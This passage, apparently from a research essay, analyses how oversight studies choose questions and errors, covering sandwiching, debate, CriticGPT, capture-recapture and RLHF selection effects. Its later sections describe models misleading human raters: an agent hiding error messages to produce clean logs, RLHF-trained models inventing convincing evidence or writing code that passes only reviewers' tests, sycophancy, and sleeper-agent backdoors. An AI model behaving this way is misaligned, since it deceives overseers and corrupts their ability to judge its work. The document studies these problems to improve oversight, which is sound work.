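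Regression to the mean probably explains much of that drop, but the new experts may also have had less relevant expertise or made less effort. Their score is close to the 65% on the unfiltered questions. The filters may still have affected the score, because one selected questions that experts find easy and the other selected questions that non-experts find hard, and these effects could partly cancel out.

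### Sandwiching

Questions that experts can answer and other people can't are useful for studying scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Researchers want to test oversight methods before such models exist, and they need a way to tell whether a method worked. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment now called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts judge the result at the end.

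In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version that replaced the experts with an answer key. Participants could chat with a model while answering 100 random questions from either MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, or QuALITY, a set of reading questions about stories. The team made the QuALITY task hard by allowing only five minutes per question, too little time to read the whole story, instead of selecting hard questions.

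| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best score. But the results for each task come from only four people. Five had worked on each task, and the team excluded one from each for doing too well alone, with 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Including them would raise the scores for people working alone to about 63% and 57%. Luck can't explain such high scores over 100 questions, so these two people had the skills that participants were supposed to lack. Bowman and colleagues call the exclusion "a real but unavoidable selection effect" and note that it makes cases where the model is no help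 harder to observe.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) doubted that the participants had been good at judging the model's answers. They reanalysed the data and found that on MMLU, people who had more than one exchange with the model about a question were less likely to get it right. Participants could produce this pattern by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. A person and model working this way can score higher than either would alone, even if the person never catches a mistake by the model. The advantage would shrink as models learn the things that only the person knew.

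To limit the role of prior knowledge, Recchia and colleagues chose questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions, selected so that GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three correctly. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model. This time the combination did worse than the model by itself, which was right 75% of the time.

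The same problem arose here, where the researchers had filtered questions by a model's answers. Each of the 192 participants had one question that GPT-3.5 had previously got wrong, and 72 (38%) reached the correct answer to it. In 20 of those 72 conversations, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer when the participant asked, so the participant had no error to catch. The 75% also dates from when the researchers selected the questions, so a fairer comparison would ask the model again.

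### Debates over filtered questions

In a debate, two experts argue for different answers and a less informed judge decides between them. The hope is that a liar will find it hard to win when an equally able opponent can point out the lie. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) with 19 people, most of them students from a university debating team. The debaters could read a story from QuALITY and show short quotations from it, while the judge could see only the arguments and the quotations.

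They began with the HARD questions and narrowed them further.

- By their description, every untimed reader had to have chosen the correct answer, where Pang and colleagues had required only a majority.
- The untimed readers had to have said that answering took more than a sentence or two of the text, so that a debater couldn't settle the matter with a single quotation.
- The team used only science-fiction stories, so that judges couldn't rely on general knowledge.
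- They reduced the four options to two: the correct answer and the wrong one that untimed readers had most often named as the best distractor.

Judges were right in 84% of debates. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, and judges were right in 74% of cases. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, the team found no difference between debate and consultancy.

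The filters suited the experiment's purpose. Before hearing any argument, judges gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct in 91% of debates, so their correct judgments came almost entirely from the arguments. But neither 84% nor 74% is an estimate of how often people correctly judge AI answers in general, because most questions are easier and the judge usually knows something about the subject.

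Requiring every untimed reader to agree may also have helped debate succeed, because it ensures that the honest debater has a text that supports the correct answer clearly enough to convince three to five independent readers. If experts disagree about a question, the honest debater may have no such evidence to quote, and debate might have a smaller advantage or none.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes a similar experiment with AI debaters and 30 human judges who could not see the text. It had no human experts of its own for comparison and used the 89% that Pang and colleagues had measured on HARD. That figure comes from new readers, so the filter did not inflate it, but it is the majority vote of three people and isn't strictly comparable with the score of one judge. (Wen and colleagues also took their reading questions from QuALITY.)

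### What hard questions can and cannot measure

The main argument for using hard questions is that they leave room for improvement. Suppose a form of assistance removes 40% of people's mistakes, and a researcher collects 200 verdicts with it and 200 without. On questions that people get right 95% of the time, accuracy rises to 97%. The researcher would probably miss this 2-point gain, which is about one standard error. On questions that people get right half the time, accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, a gain of more than four standard errors. An experiment on easy questions would need far more verdicts to detect the benefit of the same assistance.

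A gain on hard questions doesn't transfer directly to daily work. If one in twenty of a reviewer's outputs is hard and the rest are easy, accuracy without help is about 93%, and assistance that removes 40% of errors adds about 3 points. A news report that "people miss half of AI errors, and the new tool adds 20 points" would get both figures wrong for daily work. The 40% reduction may not hold either, because a tool that corrects people on hard questions could mislead them on easy ones that they would have got right alone.

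How hard a question is also depends on who answers it and under what conditions. The HARD questions in QuALITY were hard for people who had 45 seconds, but people with enough time got 89% of them right, so a study in which reviewers can read the whole text isn't testing them on especially difficult material. GPQA's questions were hard for people from outside the field, so a company whose reviewers are specialists can't use those people's 34% accuracy to predict how its reviewers will perform.

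### Where models now stand

Sandwiching requires a model that is worse than the experts, but the best models now outscore the experts on GPQA. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out. In September 2024, OpenAI reported 78% for its o1 model, above the newly recruited experts. Artificial Analysis now lists GPT-6 Astra first, with 96.3%. Vals AI, another company that tests models, lists a top score of 95.45% on its *GPQA Diamond* page as of September 1, 2026, and no longer runs the benchmark on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated".

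The best model that Pang and colleagues tested on QuALITY in 2021 scored 55.4%, and the model in the sandwiching experiment scored 66.9% a year later. Those models are obsolete, but a debate experiment can still use the questions, because hiding the story from the judge creates the gap in knowledge.

When a model scores high, researchers have few errors to use in tests of oversight. A model that gets 96.3% of 198 questions right makes about seven mistakes. A researcher studying how often people catch that model's errors would have only those mistakes to show participants, unless the researcher used a weaker model or planted errors.

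Some of the seven may not be mistakes. Based on the experts' answers, up to 35% of the questions GPQA's team collected could be faulty, or up to 26% after allowing for mistakes that the experts admitted. The share in Diamond is probably much smaller, but an expert can agree with a faulty key for the wrong reason. A key can also be right when the question is faulty. One physics question had incorrect wording and an incorrect formula, but a physicist could still tell that the key's answer was correct. As a model's score approaches 100%, its remaining disagreements with the key are increasingly likely to be due to errors in the key. In those cases, a reviewer who accepts the model's correct answer is marked wrong.

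### Outputs with no answer key

Every study described so far has a way to check whether participants were right, which restricts the items to outputs that somebody can already check. People most need help with outputs that nobody can check yet, such as a new scientific claim, a long-term forecast or the design of a system too large for any one person to understand. In the bias formula, these outputs have a target weight tᵢ above zero and a study weight sᵢ of zero. Their pᵢ is also unknown, so researchers can't calculate the bias or correct for it by reweighting.

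The size of the bias depends on what share of outputs experts cannot settle and how badly people judge those outputs. Suppose experts can settle 70% of the outputs that a team reviews, and the team judges 80% of those correctly. If the team judges 60% of the rest correctly, its overall accuracy is 74%, but a study limited to outputs that experts can settle would report 80%. If the team does no better than guessing on the rest, its overall accuracy is 71%. Its accuracy on the rest could also fall below 50% if the model's wrong answers are more persuasive than its right ones.

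Sandwiching is meant to get around this problem. The participants get questions whose answers the researcher can check but they can't, so their position resembles that of experts supervising a model that knows more than any human. Bowman and colleagues hope to find methods that work on the first attempt, without feedback from experts, across many tasks and increasingly capable models. Success on many tasks would be some evidence that a method will also work where no expert can check the answers.

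The comparison has weak points, several of which Bowman and colleagues acknowledge. They showed participants the correct answer after every question, feedback that nobody supervising a model on an unsolved problem would get. It probably taught the participants little, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. But it spared them the harder task of deciding when their method was reliable enough to trust. The questions were also multiple-choice, a format the model had some training on because it is common on the web. Finally, the participants lacked knowledge that other people have already written down and agreed on, whereas a future model's advantage might be something no human has worked out.

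When experts grade the work, researchers don't need an answer key and can include tasks that have no single correct answer, provided expert judgment on those tasks is reliable. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert guides a model in writing a document, and an expert who took no part judges how well the result matches what the user wanted.

Epoch AI suggests two other sources of tasks for testing models. Researchers can submit AI work to people who already judge human work, as when the official judges graded AI solutions at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They can also use unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check.

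Unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check could also provide items for oversight studies. Reviewers would judge a proposed solution before the computer checks it, and no expert could have told them the answer. The results would apply only to problems with an automatic check, and in practice people would use that check instead of a reviewer. Researchers can also record reviewers' verdicts on a forecast and wait for the outcome, though the model may be out of date by then.

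## Planted, natural and already caught errors

Researchers who study oversight need outputs with known errors so that they can score participants. They can have people plant errors in sound outputs, look for natural errors that a model made in ordinary use, or reuse natural errors that a reviewer has already reported. Already caught errors tend to be easier to catch than average, so they make participants look better at oversight than they are. Planted errors can bias the result in either direction, depending on who planted them and how.

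### Two sets of bugs in the CriticGPT study

OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on ratings from paid contractors, who sometimes overlooked bugs in its code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques that point out such bugs. They compared its critiques with ones written by ChatGPT and by contractors on two sets of short answers, mostly in Python.

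For one set, contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The team asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three tries. This selection is adversarial but mild. A bug that the critic catches half the time has an 88% chance (1 − 0.5³) of passing the check, and even one that it catches 90% of the time has a 27% chance. The team also didn't strictly enforce the rule. The rule still made the bugs noticeably subtler, perhaps because contractors tried something harder after watching the critic catch an easy bug.

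The other set contained answers with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. An earlier rater had given each answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

McAleese and colleagues describe the already caught bugs as more natural but typically easier for people to spot, and the planted bugs as harder and on average more severe. A chart in their appendix supports the claims about difficulty and severity. Contractors' critiques more often covered every clear and severe problem for the already caught bugs, and raters gave the planted bugs higher severity scores.

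Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, then because they lacked specialist knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and finally because some of the bugs were very hard. The check against an AI critic removed bugs that a model caught easily, so it should have made the models' lead smaller and can't explain it.

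The models' advantage did depend on where the bugs came from. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time when the bugs were planted, but preferred CriticGPT's only 63% of the time when a person had already caught the bugs. A change of this size shows that the source of the errors can affect a comparison between people and machines, although the figures measure preferences rather than catch rates. Training probably also contributed to the drop, because most of CriticGPT's training data came from planted bugs, and the version without an extra search step learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among them.

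McAleese and colleagues had good reasons for planting bugs. Many unedited answers contain no serious error, and when one does, the person judging a critique may not notice that the critique missed it. With a written description of a planted bug, that person knows what to look for, and raters agreed with each other more often when they had such a description. Editing ChatGPT's answers also kept the code close to what the model normally writes, which using an existing collection of bugs would not have done. The team still lists the difference between planted bugs and natural model errors as a key limitation.

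The results are from 2024. The answers were short, and each error was in one place. OpenAI later wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. OpenAI also built a code reviewer that can run programs and read a whole project.

### Why already caught errors are easier

OpenAI's public summary of the project, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), calls the already caught bugs "naturally occurring". They are, but they include only the natural bugs that a person noticed. A reader who sees "natural" in a paper should check how the researchers found the errors.

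The size of the bias depends on how much the errors vary in difficulty. Let pᵢ be the probability that a reviewer catches error i. If an equally able reviewer, working independently, has already chosen the errors by catching them, each error's chance of being in the set is proportional to pᵢ. New reviewers will then score

catch rate on already caught errors = mean of pᵢ + (variance of pᵢ ÷ mean of pᵢ)

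Suppose a model's outputs contain 100 errors. Reviewers have an 80% chance of catching each of 50 easy errors and a 20% chance of catching each of 50 hard ones, so their true catch rate is 50%. The first reviewer catches 40 easy errors and 10 hard ones. A second reviewer who sees only those 50 errors will catch about 32 of the easy ones and 2 of the hard ones, a catch rate of 68%. If every error were equally hard to catch, the second reviewer's catch rate would be an unbiased estimate of the true rate.

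McAleese and colleagues also looked for problems that raters had missed. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

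The two percentages aren't directly comparable. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, and a confident critique may have persuaded some contractors that a sound answer was flawed. But the first raters had clearly missed some real errors, and a test set built from their complaints would leave those errors out.

Studies of AI in medicine also often depend on what reviewers notice. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians drafted 7,545 notes using software that listens to consultations, and assessed 356 of the notes for errors. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians reported 11 inaccuracies in AI summaries of simulated patient records. In one summary, the dose of a diabetes drug went up because the disease was becoming less well controlled, but according to the full record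 it went up because the patient had tolerated the smaller dose.

Counts like these help identify what kinds of error occur, but they can't provide a catch rate because nobody knows how many errors the clinicians overlooked. The overlooked errors probably also differ in kind from the reported ones. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, warns that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reviewer has to notice that something is absent.

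### Planted errors that are too hard

People who plant errors may try to hide them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an earlier OpenAI paper, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid labellers to summarise one aspect of a long passage, such as a story's setting. Each labeller wrote an honest summary and a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. A model wrote a third summary. Other labellers, with no time limit, then listed every fault they could find, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model.

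The writer of each misleading summary checked whether the other labellers had found the intended flaw. Labellers working alone found it 27% of the time, and those with the model's critiques 45%, each with a standard error of 5 points. Labellers working alone reported at least one fault in 54% of the model's own summaries, and those with critiques in 78%.

The 27% is a share of known flaws, while the 54% is the share of summaries in which somebody reported any fault, so the two figures don't show that people find a model's natural flaws twice as easily as hidden ones. If every report was correct, at least 78% of the model's summaries were flawed, and labellers working alone caught at most 69% (54/78) of the flawed ones. But not every report was correct. On the misleading summaries, the researchers accepted only 73% of the critiques from people working alone and 71% from people with help.

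Saunders and colleagues used planted flaws because an increase in reported flaws could mean either that the model's critiques helped people find real flaws or that they led people to report false ones. The rise from 27% to 45% in the share of planted flaws found can't come from false reports, because each planted flaw was known in advance. It is therefore good evidence that the critiques helped, even though 27% probably underestimates how often people notice ordinary mistakes.

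The scoring rule also affects the result. Labellers working alone made an average of 0.62 valid criticisms of each misleading summary, so they often found a real fault other than the intended one. A researcher who accepted any valid criticism would probably report a much higher catch rate than 27%.

### Planted errors that are too easy

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment in which 35 students, academics and developers found most of the planted errors. Each participant wrote one small Java method alone and another with an AI chat assistant. For a third task, they read only the description. The experimenter then made four small changes to each participant's own solutions and five to a prepared solution for the third task. A typical change replaced a plus with a minus or added one to a number. Participants had to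 find the changes without running the code.

| Code | Planted errors found | Share of markings that were wrong | Finds credited to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2.4% | 59.3% |
| Produced with the AI assistant | 80.0% | 3.4% | 34.3% |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 12.7% | n/a |

Participants found many of the errors because they remembered the earlier code. Nobody can catch a model's natural errors this way, because those errors are there from the start. If participants would have missed every error they credited to memory, their catch rate would fall from 80% to about 53% on the AI-assisted code, and from 88.5% to about 36% on their own code. They would surely have found some of those errors by reasoning, so their catch rates without memory would lie in between. Participants also knew that every program contained errors.

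Oertel and colleagues wanted to compare how well people understood the three kinds of code, and planting the same types of error in each made the comparison fairer. The 80% figure does not estimate how often developers catch an AI assistant's bugs.

Dissanayake and colleagues also controlled the defects in their coding-agent experiment, but participants found and repaired only 39% of the silent ones. Nobody had seen an earlier, correct version of that code. The participants and tasks differed too, so the gap between 39% and 80% doesn't measure the effect of any single choice. But it does show that readers can infer little about how hard the errors were from the word "planted" alone.

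*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives an even wider range, with AI models as the reviewers. Claude caught all five textbook bugs in every run, including an off-by-one error in splitting results into pages. Other planted bugs violated only an industry's conventions, such as an insurance calculation that assumed every year has 365 days. In an extended test of four models from three developers, catch rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. Each experiment used only five bugs, so an average would mean little, but a researcher could have reported almost any catch rate by choosing which bugs to plant.

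### How natural errors differ from planted ones

Models make some mistakes that a person planting bugs might not think of. In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) classified 333 bugs from three older models, Codex, CodeGen and PanGu-Coder, into ten patterns. In one example, Codex was asked to return a program's option flags as text. It wrote plausible code that also sorted the flags alphabetically, but nobody had asked for the sorting, and it made the result wrong. Tambon and colleagues say a human developer would rarely do this.

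Code from newer models also differs from human code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared code written by people with code written by ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The models' code was simpler and more repetitive but had more high-risk security vulnerabilities. The human code had more problems that make code hard to maintain. Planted bugs that resemble typical human mistakes may therefore not test the skills needed to review AI code.

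Software engineers have long compared planted faults with real ones, though they were evaluating automatic test suites, not human reviewers. According to *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), earlier experiments found that small changes to code made by fixed rules, if carefully selected, gave a good indication of how well tests catch real faults, but that faults planted by hand made the tests look worse than they were. The bugs in the CriticGPT study resemble the hand-planted faults, while those used by Oertel and colleagues resemble the rule-based changes.

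*Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) reports the objection that a single rule-based edit is unlike most real faults, which often require fixes in several places. A reviewer may easily spot a plus sign changed to a minus but miss that two functions make incompatible assumptions. McAleese and colleagues didn't test errors spread over many lines. They suggest training models to plant bugs, which might produce errors closer to the ones models usually make.

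A similar problem affects false statements in text. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) argues that errors researchers deliberately induce in a model inevitably differ from errors in real use. It therefore takes its test cases from a collection of a million real conversations. These cases are for testing automatic detectors, but researchers could use the same kind of collection for experiments with people.

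### Finding natural errors without a human reviewer

Researchers can use automatic tests to find natural errors without relying on people to notice them. Tambon and colleagues started with 1,997 pieces of model-written code that had failed tests or crashed, and took a sample balanced across the three models.

Using tests to find bugs also biases the sample, because tests miss some bugs. When code has to pass the same tests before review, the bugs that reach reviewers are mostly the ones the tests missed. The sample by Tambon and colleagues is therefore a better guide to what models get wrong than to what reviewers see. The researchers also left out functions that depend on the rest of a project, because the prompt often didn't contain enough information to write them correctly.

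McAleese and colleagues used tests in a smaller experiment on difficult competition problems. Contractors saw two ChatGPT solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running either. They did worse on harder problems, and critiques from an early critic model did not help significantly. The team had to generate many solutions to each hard problem to find one that passed. The failing solutions contained natural errors that people struggle to see, but a reviewer at work rarely has a correct solution to compare with the faulty one.

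Some recent experiments use model-written errors or AI labels but don't measure a catch rate.

- For *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners read code from a language model, half of which was wrong. They showed that they understood the code in only 52 of 160 tasks, and did worse when it had bugs.
- *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the brain activity of 27 people while they viewed model-written text with and without false content.
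- *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read code that people had written, some of it labelled as AI-generated. This isolates the effect of the label, but any bugs in the code are human ones.

Tests that use planted, natural or already caught errors don't show how often people catch a model's mistakes. Findings about natural errors also become outdated, partly because training can make a model's errors harder to see.

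### Estimating how many errors nobody found

When no test or answer key is available, researchers can estimate the number of missed errors from the overlap between the errors that different reviewers find. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from biology. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's first use in software inspection to 1992.

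Suppose two reviewers independently check the same outputs. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 of the errors are the same. The first reviewer found 20 of the second reviewer's 30 errors, which suggests a catch rate of two thirds. If 40 errors are two thirds of the total, the total is 60:

estimated total = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) ÷ errors found by both = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

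Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors out of an estimated 60, so an estimated 10 remain. A researcher who treated the 50 as the complete set would calculate catch rates of 80% and 60%, instead of about 67% and 50%. With numbers this small, the estimate of 60 has a standard error of about 5, even if all the method's assumptions hold.

The formula allows the reviewers to differ in ability but assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. If some errors are harder for everyone, both reviewers will tend to find the same easy ones. This large overlap makes the reviewers look thorough, so the estimate comes out too low. In the extreme case, the outputs could contain another 40 errors that neither reviewer can see. The counts would still be 40, 30 and 20, and the estimate would still be 60, although the true total would be 100.

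The earlier example of 50 easy and 50 hard errors is a less extreme case. Two reviewers would each find about 50 errors, with 34 in common, and the formula would give a total of about 74 instead of 100.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* tested several versions of the method on real software inspections. They tended to underestimate the number of defects, most of all with fewer than four inspectors. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) recommends a version that allows errors to differ in difficulty, together with a calculation called the jackknife. In its simplest form, the jackknife uses the number of errors that only one reviewer found as a sign of how many nobody found. With k reviewers,

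estimated total = errors found + (k − 1)/k × errors found by exactly one reviewer

The table applies this formula to the example with 100 errors.

| Reviewers | Errors found | Found by exactly one | Jackknife estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 32 | 82 |
| 3 | 74 | 24 | 90 |
| 4 | 79 | 22 | 96 |

The jackknife won't always come this close, and it can also overshoot. No calculation can reveal errors that every reviewer is certain to miss, but a different kind of check, such as an automatic test or a specialist, may uncover some of them.

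The two-reviewer estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on security and the other on calculations, they will find few of the same errors even if each is thorough. An overlap of 10 instead of 20 would double the estimate to 120. False alarms also raise the estimate. If 5 of the first reviewer's 40 errors weren't real and the second reviewer didn't report them, the correct estimate would be 35 × 30 ÷ 20 = 52.5. Somebody therefore has to verify the reported errors before counting the overlap, and the reviewers mustn't discuss their findings beforehand.

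Planted errors offer another way to estimate the total number of natural errors. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted errors and find 30 natural ones, their catch rate on planted errors is 75%, which suggests 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 natural errors. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that this method, called error seeding, assumes that planted and natural errors are equally hard to find. If reviewers catch 90% of natural errors, the total is about 33, and if they catch 50%, it is 60.

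A researcher can partly check this assumption by giving several reviewers outputs that contain both planted and natural errors. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of the planted errors, and the overlap between the natural errors she and a second reviewer find suggests that she catches 67% of those. The planted errors are then probably too easy, because the 67% is usually an overestimate when errors vary in difficulty. If she catches only 50% of the planted errors, the check is inconclusive, since her true rate for natural errors could also be 50% or lower.

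## Outputs trained to win approval

The results of a test built from a model's natural errors apply only to the version that made them. Developers often then train the model on people's ratings, and this changes which errors remain. If reviewers overlook a certain kind of error, outputs that contain it get good ratings, and training can make them more common. People may then catch a smaller share of the later model's errors than the original test suggests.

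### How training on ratings selects outputs

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict the raters' preferences. They then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

In idealised form, this training multiplies the frequency of each possible output by a factor that grows with its reward, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows:

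new frequency = old frequency × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β is the strength of the training, and Z rescales the frequencies so they add up to 1. Real training only approximates this formula. A researcher who keeps the best of several outputs makes a similar selection, but training builds the selection into the model, so it affects everything the model produces afterwards.

Suppose 60% of a model's outputs are correct, 20% are subtly wrong and 20% are obviously wrong. The reward for each output is the share of reviewers who approve it, and β is 4.

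| Output | Reviewers who approve | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Subtle error | 80% | 20% | 18% |
| Obvious error | 20% | 20% | 2% |

Training has cut the share of the model's outputs that are wrong from 40% to 20%. But nearly all the remaining errors are subtle, so reviewers' catch rate falls from 50% to 25%. Of every 100 outputs, reviewers now approve about 15 that are wrong, down from 20. A researcher who applied the old catch rate to the new model would expect only 10.

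*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives when training makes a flaw more common. Under the formula above, the change in the flaw's frequency equals the covariance, over the original model's outputs, between having the flaw and the factor by which training multiplies an output's frequency. This has the same form as the bias formula for item choice. A flaw can't become more common if the original model never produces it. When training is weak, a flaw becomes more common if outputs with it get a higher average reward than outputs without it.

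They tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each question that contained such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from ever larger batches made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

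The effect on an oversight study also depends on whether its participants overlook the same things as the people whose ratings trained the model. If the raters never checked quotations but the participants check every one, invented quotations may become more common without becoming harder to catch.

Raters may also see only part of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a failed installation leaves the same clean log as one it never attempted. If raters aren't suspicious enough of clean logs, training favours suppressing the errors. Lang and colleagues prove that when the behaviour that looks best to raters isn't the best behaviour, training towards it makes raters overestimate the work more, makes the agent sacrifice quality to avoid being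 underestimated, or both. The proof assumes that raters don't know how the agent behaves. If they did know and reasoned perfectly, they would discount the clean log, and the problem would disappear.

### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues measured the effect with human reviewers. They used two small models of about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading questions and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, and compared each before and after RLHF.

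The reading questions came from QuALITY, each reduced to two answer options. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. The team trained the model once with a task-specific reward model, based on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and once with a general reward model, based on user preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models.

For programming, they used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems, but had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot, participants had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated at 0.59 with participants' verdicts, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

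Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers to the reading questions, with three minutes per question and access to the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. They judged outputs for 250 questions from each dataset without knowing which version of the model had produced them. The catch rates below are 100% minus the team's "false positive" rates.

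| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 70.4% | 52.1% |

A test that used only the earlier models' errors would therefore have overstated the catch rate for the trained models by 18 to 24 percentage points. Participants approved the trained models' outputs more often than the earlier models' outputs (by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points, in the order of the table), but the trained models' outputs were hardly more often correct.

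The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the readers under the two rewards, and for 90% of the programmers, so a few gullible participants can't explain the increase. People didn't try less hard, either. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so participants relied on running tests. The programs often passed every test the participants wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clearer structure made the error easier to find.

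### Which questions the figures cover

Wen and colleagues selected the 250 questions in each comparison from the dataset according to which versions of the model answered them correctly. They first drew 100 questions that both versions got right and 100 that both got wrong. They later added 50 that only one version got right, and weighted the verdicts to restore the true proportions. If only one version was right on 30% of all questions, for example, each of those 50 would count 1.5 times, because they make up only 20% of the sample.

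Weighting removes the expected bias from the error and approval rates, because the answer keys and official tests showed which group each question belonged to. It also adds random error, because 50 questions represent all the cases in which training made a right answer wrong or the reverse.

The catch rates come only from questions that both versions got wrong, about 100 per comparison. The reading questions had two options, so both versions must have argued for the same wrong answer, and only their arguments differed. But this restriction excludes errors that training introduced or fixed, so neither version's catch rate covers all of its errors.

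The restriction may also affect how high the catch rates are, because programming problems that both versions fail are probably harder than average, and their solutions may be harder to judge. This matters less for the reading questions, where the model did little better than guessing. In their re-examination of the experiment, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) put the model's accuracy at about 52% before training with the general reward and 50% after.

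The overall results allow a rough check on the restricted ones. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that with the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points and the error rate by 7.4, while correctness fell by 1.8 points. These figures imply that people approved about 9 more wrong outputs in every 100 and rejected about 2 fewer correct ones. Since about half of the outputs were wrong, the catch rate for all errors must have fallen by roughly 17 points, compared with 23.5 on the questions that both versions got wrong. Chance could explain the difference, since there were so few questions.

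Wen and colleagues also counted uncertain answers in a way that raises the catch rates. Participants rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and only 75% and 100% counted as approval. A participant who answered 50% for a wrong output therefore counted as having caught it.

In a follow-up experiment, the team rewarded the models for being correct instead of for winning approval. On a random 160 of the 250 questions, correctness improved and misses rose much less than before, which supports the view that the flawed reward caused the original effect. But on the reading questions, the model's arguments were often unconvincing and left people unsure, so part of the improvement came from people hesitating rather than detecting errors.

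### Induced and unintended misleading outputs

Most earlier experiments on misleading models induced the behaviour on purpose. One team instructed a model to deceive people. Another trained a "sleeper agent", a model that writes vulnerable code when a trigger appears in the prompt. A third designed its rewards to be easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues wanted to study misleading outputs that arise unintentionally from ordinary training.

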